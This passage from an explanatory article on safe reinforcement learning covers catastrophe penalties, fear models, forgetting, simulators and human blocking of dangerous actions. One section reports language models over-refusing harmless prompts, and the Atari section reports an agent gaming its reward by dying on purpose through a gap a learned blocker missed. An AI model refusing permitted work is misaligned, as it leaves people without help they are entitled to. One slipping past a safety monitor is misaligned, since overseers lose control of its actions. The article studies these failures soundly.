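| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with the context model | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The context model probably accounts for much of this result. In a separate test where every episode started in the centre of the map, it performed much better than plain TD3. The agent could choose well from its current position alone, so Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalisation rather than memory.

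### When an early ending helps

The walking tasks gave the opposite result from the lava map. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, without their usual survival bonus. Plain TD3 and the version with a context model both learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued.

The difference probably comes from where the useful states are. A walking robot starts upright and should stay upright, so ending the episode when it falls removes only time on the floor. In the maze, the target lies past the lava, so every early ending removes a chance to find it. Designers can therefore expect early endings to slow exploration when the agent must pass close to danger to do its task.

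Ending an episode at the first violation can work even when the task permits some violations. In PointGoal and CarGoal, an agent navigates around hazards and may touch them up to 25 or 50 times per episode. Sun and colleagues tried ending the episode at the first touch instead. In CarGoal, this produced lower costs and higher rewards than showing the agent its remaining allowance and ending the episode only when the allowance ran out.

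They also give a case where this simplification must fail. The agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and may cross it once. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring. Their theorem allows any sufficiently low r_e, but in their experiments lower values made agents more cautious and reduced both cost and task reward.

### The SafeLife sweep

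A penalty sweep trains the same agent with penalties of different sizes to see where its behaviour changes. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes one in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles with patterns of living cells. The agent has a task to complete, and a coefficient, λ, sets how much reward it loses for disturbing other patterns. These side effects are milder than a catastrophe, but penalizing them can also discourage the agent from trying.

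In the easiest task, removing patterns, small values of λ made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agent had stopped doing the task. No value in between worked well, since safety improved only after performance had dropped, and over part of the range both were poor.

That middle range suggests poor learning. With perfect learning, raising λ would lower task reward only if side effects also fell, since otherwise the policy from the lower λ would still be better. If task reward falls and side effects do not, the agent has failed to find a policy that would earn more total reward.

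A harder task required the agent to create patterns without damaging others in the way. The score was:

75 × task reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that completed the whole task in 1,000 steps would score 75, and side effects of 0.375 would reduce that score to 0. Every agent in this sweep scored below 0, so each would have done better by standing still.

The discount factor, γ, also affects whether an agent attempts a task. In the creation task, the researchers kept γ at 0.97 because agents early in training often destroy the patterns they have just made. If an agent earns 1 point for a pattern and loses 1 point for destroying it 20 steps later, the discounted total is 0.46. With γ at 0.999, the total would be only 0.02, and the agent would have almost no reason to create anything. However, a low γ also weakens the penalty for a delayed catastrophe.

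In a third task, the agent had to find an exit, and the sweep varied both the penalty λ and the discount factor γ. The score depended much more on λ than on γ, which had only a weak effect. Higher penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial. At all tested values of λ and γ, no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the fragile green ones.

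### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues' suggestion of raising a low collision penalty as driving improves can also keep the delivery robot trying. The table uses assumed fall rates to show which values of C suit each level of skill:

| Stage | Corridor falls | Stairs falls | Corridor is best when C is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0 and 60 |
| Improving | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 12 and 690 |
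| Skilled | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 212 and 6,990 |

A C of 50 works for the first two stages and 500 for the last two, so the designer could start at 50 and move to 500 once the robot falls on only about 1 corridor trip in 100. The penalty of 1,960 calculated earlier becomes usable when the fall rate drops below 1 in 281. If C stays at 50 for too long, the robot will learn to take the stairs.

The schedule should follow measured skill, since a fixed timetable may raise C before the robot is ready. *GeCCo* (2025) does this for legged robots that must step on given targets. Its penalty scale starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 per difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and down when it completes fewer than 5, so a struggling robot gets smaller penalties again.

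Each change in C makes the old value estimates outdated, unless the agent has a separate critic for catastrophes. An algorithm that learns from stored experience should record that a catastrophe happened and subtract the current C when it uses the record.

A designer can also change the probability that a collision ends the episode as training progresses. In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to cross crowded rooms in simulation. At first, a collision ended the episode with probability 0.1, so the robot could usually carry on and find the goal. The probability rose to 0.5 as the robot reached more goals. *SafeExplorer* instead widens the region where the learning agent has control, and a separate recovery controller takes over outside it.

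### Other starts, demonstrations and harmless copies

**Varied starting states** give the agent experience beyond the danger without requiring it to get past the danger first. If some episodes start near the customer, the delivery robot soon learns that those states are valuable. An algorithm that stores past experience can then use old trips through the corridor to pass that value back to earlier states, so the estimated value of leaving the dock may rise before the robot leaves again.

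Chen and colleagues used the idea to give a robot more practice in situations close to a collision. When a collision ended an episode, the simulator usually returned the robot to the position and speed it had about 2 seconds before the impact. A robot restored too late would be unable to avoid the collision. In the hardest rooms, the full system reached the goal in 90 per cent of trials and collided in 5 per cent. Without the restarts and the schedule for ending episodes, the figures were 83 and 8 per cent. The test removed both together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Restoring an exact speed and posture is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

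**Demonstrations** raise the agent's starting skill, so its first attempts are good enough to repeat. In the button task, Braun and colleagues first used an evolutionary method to find complete movements that worked. Half of each training batch then came from the best quarter of these movements. With the raised collision penalties, the return fell, but every policy still pressed the button.

Demonstrations can also hide a bad reward. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier driving system whose reward penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress. Under that reward, staying parked would have been optimal in traffic that reacts to the car. The system learned to drive partly because it was also trained to imitate recorded driving. Designers should therefore check which policy maximizes the reward separately from the demonstrations, as in the earlier parked-car test.

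**A harmless copy of the task**, such as a simulator, protects the robot but doesn't by itself keep it exploring near danger. With C at 1,000, an untrained simulated robot still has an expected return of −94 in the corridor, so the designer also has to lower or remove the penalty in the copy. Yun and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor with a penalty for leaving the safe region. To avoid poor early exploration, they started from a policy that had already learned to follow the flight path without that penalty.

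The agent then has to keep enough of its skill after the designer adds the penalty. A delivery robot that practises with no penalty will learn to use the stairs, so a small C is better than none if the copy includes both routes. The designer should also allow for differences between the copy and the real building. If the robot falls on 1 corridor trip in 1,000 in simulation but 1 in 100 in reality, a C of 1,000 makes each real trip worth −3.1, and the robot may retreat to the dock after all.

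Raising the penalty gradually is usually the easiest remedy to add, because it needs no demonstrations or special resets. If even a small penalty stops the agent from discovering the task, demonstrations or varied starting states are more likely to help.

### Language models that refuse too much

A language model can become too cautious and refuse harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Suppose a helpful answer earns a reward of 1, a harmful one −10 and a refusal 0. Answering is better than refusing on average only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 11. A model that wrongly estimates the chance at 1 in 5 will refuse.

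A common test of early chat models was to ask how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a refusal to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". It adds that such refusals have become less prominent, and that both the training method and developers' choices about training data contributed to them.

Reinforcement learning can then leave a model stuck refusing a harmless prompt. Suppose the model refuses 99 per cent of the time and the algorithm compares answers in groups of eight. In about 92 per cent of groups, all eight answers will be refusals. If they get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, much like a robot that never leaves its dock.

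Over-refusal also appears in training that involves no exploration. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models then resisted more than 90 per cent of attacks, but they also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10 per cent during the early and middle stages of training. According to the paper, this happens because an update that teaches refusal on one prompt also affects prompts that the model represents similarly. The problem here is how the model generalises, so more random sampling would not necessarily fix it.

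The amount of safety training can also affect how often a model refuses, though models differ. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose above 20 per cent after nearly 4,000 training examples, while the other models' rates stayed relatively stable. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was also the safest model in the comparison.

One remedy is to train on harmless examples close to the boundary. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies the features of harmful prompts that trigger refusals, then generates harmless prompts containing those features. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can trigger refusals but are normal in database programming. In one test with Llama 2, adding general instruction data sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. With the generated prompts, these refusals stayed much lower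 and safety still improved. Training on such prompts, like restarting a robot just before a collision, gives the agent practice where it has to tell safe from unsafe.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmless prompts into reinforcement learning to prevent a collapse into refusal. It also argues that models explore too little while reasoning. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning of four open models mostly stayed safe. When the reasoning became harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

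They therefore rewarded a model for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text, harmful reasoning kept increasing, spread to harmless prompts and made the answers less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training stable. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusal among the open models of its size that they tested. Its reasoning can contain harmful material by design, so a developer would have to consider who can read it.

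## Counting the catastrophes that training will cost

An agent that practises near danger will sometimes fail. Failures in a simulator waste only computing time, but before training a real robot, the designer should estimate how many to expect. Some are necessary because the agent can learn about the penalty only by receiving it. Others come from random exploration or from forgetting, and can continue long after the agent has learned its task.

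### Why the penalty needs a catastrophe

The argument that an agent has to fail before a penalty can teach it has three premises:

1. A penalty changes the agent only through data that contain the penalty.
2. The agent starts with no model of its environment, no demonstrations and no other knowledge of the danger.
3. Such an agent gets data containing the penalty only by causing the catastrophe.

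Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Trial without Error* that reinforcement learning alone cannot produce an agent that never causes a catastrophe during training. They allow that an agent may learn to avoid a catastrophic action from its experience with a similar one, so a robot that has slipped off a kerb may already avoid stairs. An agent may also stay safe because its ordinary rewards lead it elsewhere, but then the penalty has contributed nothing.

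Each way to avoid real catastrophes during training makes one of these premises false. Demonstrations, a model or built-in knowledge give the agent something to start with. A person can block a dangerous action but still apply the penalty, so the agent is penalized without a catastrophe. In a simulator, the catastrophe is only simulated.

Built-in knowledge may reduce failures without eliminating them. In one experiment from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent started with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe and expanded it as it learned. It failed four times in 20 training episodes, the last time in episode 15.

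### How many catastrophes an estimate takes

One fall shows that a route can be dangerous, but the agent also needs to know how often falls happen, because it weighs the penalty by its probability. If each of n episodes ends in catastrophe with probability q, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error, which for a rare catastrophe is about:

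1/√(nq)

The product nq is the expected number of catastrophes, so the accuracy depends on how many catastrophes the agent has experienced, however rare they are.

| Typical error in the estimated fall rate | Falls needed | Trips by the stairs | Trips by the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Estimating the probability of a fall to an accuracy of 10 per cent takes 100 falls, and a safer route needs more trips to produce them. At $800 of damage per fall, as in the earlier pricing example, the repairs cost $80,000.

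With too few trips, the robot may see no falls. The chance that 1,000 corridor trips contain none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A robot trained only on trips without a fall would treat the corridor as risk-free, and a penalty of a million would have the same effect as a penalty of 0. The robot needs about 3,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of at least one fall.

A larger C doesn't change these numbers, because it multiplies the average penalty and the sampling error equally. It can help the designer choose between two routes, but only up to a point. Suppose the robot takes each route equally often, and the designer wants the difference between the routes' average returns to be twice its typical sampling error.

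| C | Trips needed by each route | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6,700 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 590 | 6 |

The comparison still takes about 6 falls, however large C becomes. With C at 5,000, the corridor is slightly better than the dock, and detecting that difference takes about 25,000 corridor trips and 25 falls.

An agent may need fewer failures if it only has to sort actions into safe and unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this problem for agents with no model in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. If the designer tolerates no risk, the agent can drop an action after its first failure. An action that fails with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to detect. The delivery robot would give up the stairs after about 100 trips and the corridor after about 1,000, with one fall on each, and then stay at the dock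 forever.

If the designer tolerates some risk, one fall is not enough to reject a route. Castellano and colleagues use a test that compares two failure rates, the highest that the designer will tolerate and a lower one that is clearly acceptable. After each try, the agent adds to a running total the logarithm of:

probability of this result at the highest tolerable rate / probability of this result at the acceptable rate

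The test rejects an action when the running total of evidence against it passes a threshold. Suppose the highest tolerable rate is 5 falls per 1,000 trips, the acceptable rate is 1 per 1,000, and the designer allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable route. Each fall then adds 1.61 to the total, each safe trip subtracts 0.004, and the threshold is 3.0. The robot rejects the stairs after roughly 300 trips and 3 falls. If the acceptable rate is 4 per 1,000, the test needs about 2,500 trips and 25 falls, because each fall is weaker evidence.

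These counts assume the robot's skill stays the same, but the robot also falls while learning to walk. With C at 1,000, the untrained robot in the earlier practice example would fall about 13 times before the corridor became a better choice than the dock.

Real algorithms may also learn less from each failure than these calculations assume. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared live mice with simulated agents in a maze where a robot "predator" blew air at anything it caught. The mice avoided the predator after one encounter, while the agents typically needed several. Han and colleagues point out that evolution has already equipped mice to avoid danger, whereas the agents' networks start from scratch.

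### Failures caused by random exploration

An agent can know that an action is fatal and still take it during training. One common way to explore is to choose an action at random on a fixed share of steps, whatever the value estimates are. Suppose this share is 10 per cent, the robot has four actions, and it walks for five steps beside an edge where one action takes it over. The chance of going over is 0.1/4 = 0.025 per step, and over the whole trip it is:

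1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

Roughly 119 in every 1,000 trips therefore end in a fall, far more than the 10 falls needed to compare the two routes at C = 1,000. This rate does not depend on C. To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, the designer would have to cut the rate of random actions to 0.08 per cent, which leaves little exploration.

The penalty C can still matter if the robot has another route. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best action next. Its estimates therefore ignore the risk of a later random step, and the robot has no reason to keep away from the edge. Other algorithms include the agent's random actions in their estimates, so a larger C can lead the robot to take a detour.

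Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, tested standard Q-learning on a small grid that the agent had to cross, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and minus infinity for each collision with a wall. The shortest route went through a narrow corridor where two of the four actions led into a wall. Because the agent chose 10 per cent of its actions at random, it had a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wall on each step in the corridor.

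Their alternative, Assured Q-learning, keeps a separate safety record for every action in every state. When an action causes damage, the algorithm removes it from the actions permitted in that state, even for exploration. If a state has no permitted actions left, the algorithm ends the episode there and removes the actions that lead to it. The agent can therefore learn to turn back several steps before the damage.

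The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times. The Assured and standard agents learned to reach the goal at a similar speed. Total collisions levelled off for the Assured agents but kept rising for the standard ones, because random exploration kept choosing actions that the standard agents already valued at minus infinity. The penalty was already infinite, so the improvement had to come from changing how the agent explores.

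Permanently removing an action after one failure works well if the action fails every time, as walking into a wall does. It would work less well for the delivery robot, because one accidental fall would rule out the corridor. The method also has to learn about each fatal action separately, so if the building has 50 places where the robot can step off an edge, it may need 50 falls to learn them all. A neural network can apply what it learns at one edge to the others, but it can also forget what it learned.

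### How a network forgets danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this forgetting in DQN. The algorithm learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that discards the oldest when full. Once the agent avoids a danger, it stops collecting new data there, and the old records eventually leave the buffer. The network keeps adjusting its weights to fit the remaining safe states. The same weights produce the value estimates for the dangerous states, so those estimates drift too, with no data to correct them. If they rise far enough, the agent returns to the danger, fails and must relearn to avoid it.

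Keeping every past step does not fully solve the problem, because catastrophes become a shrinking share of the data. For example, a million steps of corridor travel contain about 33,000 trips and 33 falls. If the algorithm trains on random batches of 256 steps, about 1 batch in 120 includes a fall.

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to show the effect. The player stands on a hill whose position runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each move changes the position by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but going past either end is a catastrophe that ends the episode. The player only has to climb and turn back before the top. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off.

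They also tested Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task described earlier. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Neither game had an explicit catastrophe penalty, so these results don't show whether a large C would have prevented the failures. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari games by defining certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. A person first blocked the agent's dangerous actions. The agent could then cause catastrophes, but it received a penalty for each one. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward the agent could earn in an episode.

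The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no penalty or human oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. Saunders and colleagues traced the continuing failures in *Pong* to forgetting. The *Space Invaders* result is weaker evidence about large penalties because that agent's algorithm used reward clipping.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from each buffer. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every example.

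The model's output, F(s′), lies between 0 and 1. A number λ, the fear factor, sets how strongly it affects the value estimates. In the notation used here, the targets become:

- r + γ·V(s′) − λ·F(s′) if the episode continues;
- r − λ if the step ends in a catastrophe.

A fear model lowers the value of approaching danger, even if the agent has not failed recently. In *Adventure Seeker*, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts.

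In Cart-Pole, some agents with a radius of 5 survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model warned only in the last five steps, when the pole could no longer be saved. A radius of 20 worked much better. The radius should therefore be longer than the time to failure, H, so that the warning comes while the agent can still recover.

In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three, but its effect on safety varied:

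| Game | Effect of the fear model |
|---|---|
| *Asteroids* | higher score and fewer lost lives |
| *Seaquest* | higher score but a similar rate of lost lives |
| *Freeway* | learned to score, while ordinary DQN never did |

The *Freeway* result probably reflects better exploration rather than better memory, since ordinary DQN never learned the task. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain because the fear agents received a penalty of λ for the catastrophe itself and ordinary DQN did not. But training more often on the stored catastrophes did not help. Han and colleagues found something similar in their maze, where a standard method that more often replays the most informative experiences sped up learning but barely changed the agent's routes. Multiplying the negative rewards by 200 did change the routes, though this amounts to raising C rather than improving memory.

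A fear model can also make an agent too cautious, because it penalises states from which the agent could still recover. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the average reward per step falls by at most λε, where ε is the fraction of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. With λ at 40, this guarantee is useful only if that policy spends less than 1 step in 40 there.

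The delivery robot on the stairs is outside that range. Suppose the fear radius is 5 and the robot has made 99 safe trips and fallen once. The danger buffer contains only the last five positions before the fall, while the safe buffer contains all ten positions from each safe trip. Because the model trains on equal numbers from each buffer, its output for the last five positions is about 0.67, although the chance of a fall is only 0.01. With λ at 40, the fear penalty is over 130 points on every trip, while a penalty of 40 for a fall would average 0.4 points per trip. Intrinsic fear therefore suits dangers that a good policy hardly ever approaches.

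### Learning fear from examples

The fear model still needs examples of catastrophes before it can predict them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained theirs beforehand on 38 short image sequences that approached a danger and 38 that did not. This drops the assumption that the agent starts with no knowledge, so the agent could learn to fear the danger without failing first. It lost reward when the similarity between its recent observations and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

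In the test, a simulated agent had to find a goal within 150 steps, and entering a dangerous area ended the episode with no explicit penalty. Episodes lasted 115 steps on average without the fear signal, and 129, 135 and 108 steps with it at low, medium and high thresholds. The longer episodes at the low and medium thresholds suggest that the agent avoided the danger more often, but its average task reward was almost 0 in every version. A method that started from a known good policy earned about 0.77. The fear signal may have made the agent too cautious, or the task may have been too hard for the underlying algorithm, which never reached the goal even without the signal.

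An older version of the signal, which scored single images instead of sequences, made the agent less safe. It constantly subtracted reward, about 0.5 per step on average, so ending the episode became the best choice and episodes shortened to 61 steps. A designer who adds a fear signal should repeat the earlier check for termination-seeking, because the signal acts like any other per-step penalty.

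### Whether newer methods still forget

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why agents return to danger. A constrained algorithm learns a separate estimate of future cost and prefers actions with low estimates. But the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.010, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. On average, the lower estimate is 0.0075, a quarter below the true risk. Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with averages from 1,000 episodes and found that two established methods consistently underestimated them.

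The MICE method keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost when the agent enters a similar one. The extra cost depends on the agent's distance from the ten nearest states in memory. MICE reduces this extra cost when the total cost estimate becomes too high, to prevent the excessive caution that a fear model can cause.

In eight simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE reduced violations while earning rewards similar to or higher than those of the other methods. A fixed extra cost worked less well. It lowered the task reward, and setting it to 5 produced more violations than setting it to 3.

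However, MICE does not fully address long-term forgetting, because its memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of training. An agent that avoids danger for a whole round adds nothing new to the memory. By contrast, Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer keeps old examples permanently.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. A simulated robot arm learned several tasks in sequence, such as operating a tap and pressing a button, while trying not to tip over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed. With CPO, a constrained method, violations jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which suggests that it had forgotten how to do that task safely.

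Coursey and colleagues also tested Safe EWC, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It avoided the jumps in violations but completed the tasks only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for CPO, so it may have been safer partly because it attempted less.

In a running task with a speed limit, protecting old weights without penalising violations did little to improve safety. The table gives the average total cost per task, where cost is the number of steps over the limit during training.

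| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No protection or penalty | 7,368 |
| Protect important weights | 6,423 |
| Protect important weights and subtract a penalty from the reward | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those with no penalty to the last digit, probably because a recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to the loss does not change how training adjusts the weights.

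These experiments test forgetting when the task changes, whereas DQN forgot while repeating the same task. They show that a newer constrained method can still lose safe behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens when the task stays the same. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learning tasks in sequence as a major unresolved problem. A designer who keeps training a robot after deployment should therefore plan for further catastrophes, even if the robot has not had one for a long time.

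## Teaching the danger without the catastrophe

An agent can receive a catastrophe penalty without causing real harm if the catastrophe happens in a learned model or simulator, or if a person stops the action in time. A designer can also give the agent an initial safe policy and let it depart from that policy only where evidence indicates that doing so is safe. Each approach depends on the designer's prior knowledge and can fail when that knowledge is wrong.

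### Imagined falls in a learned model

The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains an agent largely on imagined experience. The designer has to supply a test for whether any given state is a catastrophe, such as whether Hopper's height is below 0.7 metres. After collecting some data with random actions, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment for one episode and stores every step.
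2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward. They start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.
3. The algorithm recalculates the penalty, as described earlier.
4. Starting from stored states, it imagines 10 steps under the current policy and picks one of the networks at random for each step. If an imagined state fails the designer's test, the penalty goes into the target.
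5. It updates the policy and value estimates with batches that are 10 per cent real and 90 per cent imagined.

A robot that once leaned too far and recovered can therefore learn from imagined versions of that event in which it leaned further and fell. Saunders and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the way chemists avoid a substance even though nobody has ever been exposed to it.

The imagined episodes are short because prediction errors build up. If an error grows by 20 per cent per step, an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 6 centimetres after 10 steps and 38 after 20. But an imagined episode that is too short may end before the fall. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better.

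SMBPO was tested on four simulated robots: Hopper, a running "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The tests left out the usual survival bonuses, so the ordinary reward did not already encourage the robots to stay upright. The comparison included the same model-based method without a penalty, and four methods that learn a separate estimate of danger but no model of the environment. Over five runs per robot, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than those four, with far fewer safety violations. The paper plots the violations as curves and does not give totals.

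In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) repeated the test on the same robots, with three runs each. SMBPO again earned high returns with few violations, while two model-free constrained methods earned much less even after many violations.

The penalty may not account for the whole reduction in violations. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) found fewer training violations for all the model-based methods it tested, including one with no penalty. It attributed this to their need for less real data, which gives an agent fewer chances to fall during training.

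SMBPO still causes real catastrophes while its model is inaccurate, starting with the random actions that provide its first data. Averaging the networks' predictions worked better than assuming the worst one, but it can also let the agent enter a dangerous state that only one network predicts.

A model also cannot simulate a danger whose cause is missing from its data. The delivery robot could learn from ordinary driving how its wheels move near a stair edge, and then simulate going over. But if it has made 1,000 corridor trips without slipping, a million simulated trips may contain no slips either.

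An agent that is cautious about its model's errors may still not be useful. The 2025 paper *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* compared several methods, including SafeDreamer, a model-based method that aims for almost no violations. SafeDreamer came close to that goal but earned much less reward. It also failed to learn two navigation tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a dog-like robot, that model-free methods could learn.

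Zhang and Guo's own method replaces the model with a classifier that estimates the probability, p, that an action leads to a catastrophe. It subtracts λ·p from the reward at each step and ends the episode when p exceeds 0.9. The method did slightly worse than SMBPO on the ant and cheetah but better on the other two robots. The classifier still has to learn from real failures, but it can then apply what it learns to similar situations.

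Ending the episode also protects a simulated robot better than a real one. A simulator returns the robot to its starting position, but a real robot that has begun to topple keeps toppling. Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises steadily before a failure. If risk starts at 0, a threshold of 0.9 ends the episode nine-tenths of the way to the failure, which may be too late for a real robot to recover.

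An earlier warning also reduces the penalty their formula requires. For a failure after 100 steps, with γ at 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, λ must exceed about 18 with a threshold of 0.9 but only about 5 with a threshold of 0.5. The formula compares episodes of equal length, so when ordinary rewards are negative, the designer still has to check whether the agent seeks termination.

### Simulated falls and the real machine

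A designer who uses a simulator must know enough about the robot and its surroundings to model them, and the robot learns to avoid only the falls that the simulator reproduces.

Policies can perform much worse when they move from simulation to a real robot. *UniBYD* (2025) trained robot hands to handle objects, and its policies succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in simulation but only 62 per cent on the real robot. These failures were not necessarily dangerous, but just as a policy can rely on a precise grip in simulation, a walking robot's policy could rely on a precise foothold and fall without it.

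The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction or mass. The agent can still meet a safety limit averaged across versions while being dangerous in one of them. Suppose the delivery robot trains on ten simulated floors. It falls on 1 trip in 1,000 on nine of them and on 10 in 1,000 on the slippery tenth. Its average is 1.9 falls per 1,000 trips, well within a limit of 5. If the real floor is like the tenth, the robot will fall 10 times per 1,000 trips.

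Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a bound on the cost after transfer:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ·L/(1 − γ) × average prediction error

Here L measures how sharply future cost can change when the state changes slightly. With γ at 0.99, the formula multiplies prediction error by 99·L, because a small error early in an episode can affect everything that follows.

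Nobody can measure the real prediction error using only a simulator, so SPiDR estimates it by simulating each action in several versions of the simulator and measuring how much the predicted next states vary. It multiplies this variance by a constant and adds the result to the safety cost. The agent then avoids movements whose results depend heavily on the simulator's settings, even if they rarely cause a simulated fall. In tests on three simulated robots, eight versions per step were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

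The researchers then tested the policies on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with no further training. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR met them on both. On the walking robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, completed 12 per cent of its trials and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

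The agents still did their tasks despite the extra caution. The SPiDR car drove more slowly but earned more reward, because the other car often overshot its target. On the walking robot, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when transferred from simulation to reality.

SPiDR's safety proof holds only if the constant multiplying the variance is large enough, and checking this would take data from the real machine. Disagreement also reveals only errors that differ between versions. If every simulated floor is dry, all the versions will predict that running down a wet corridor is safe, and SPiDR will add almost no penalty for it.

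Saunders and colleagues argued in 2017 that it was infeasible to simulate humans accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

### A person who blocks the action

In the three Atari games mentioned earlier, Saunders and colleagues had a person block catastrophic actions before they took effect. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty.

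After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on the person's decisions, replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers first set the blocker to stop any action that looked even slightly suspicious, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
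| *Space Invaders* | shooting one's own barriers | none |
| *Road Runner* | losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The *Pong* blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment. It then replayed part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to catch it, which the blocker did not classify as dangerous. Random exploration eventually found this gap and the reward reinforced the behaviour, so the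 agent did not need to understand the blocker. Because the blocker also triggered the penalty, any dangerous action it missed was neither blocked nor penalised.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. This repair was easy in a game, but it came after the deaths that revealed the problem.

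**The labour cost** depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe:

watching time = time per observation × observations per attempt × attempts needed

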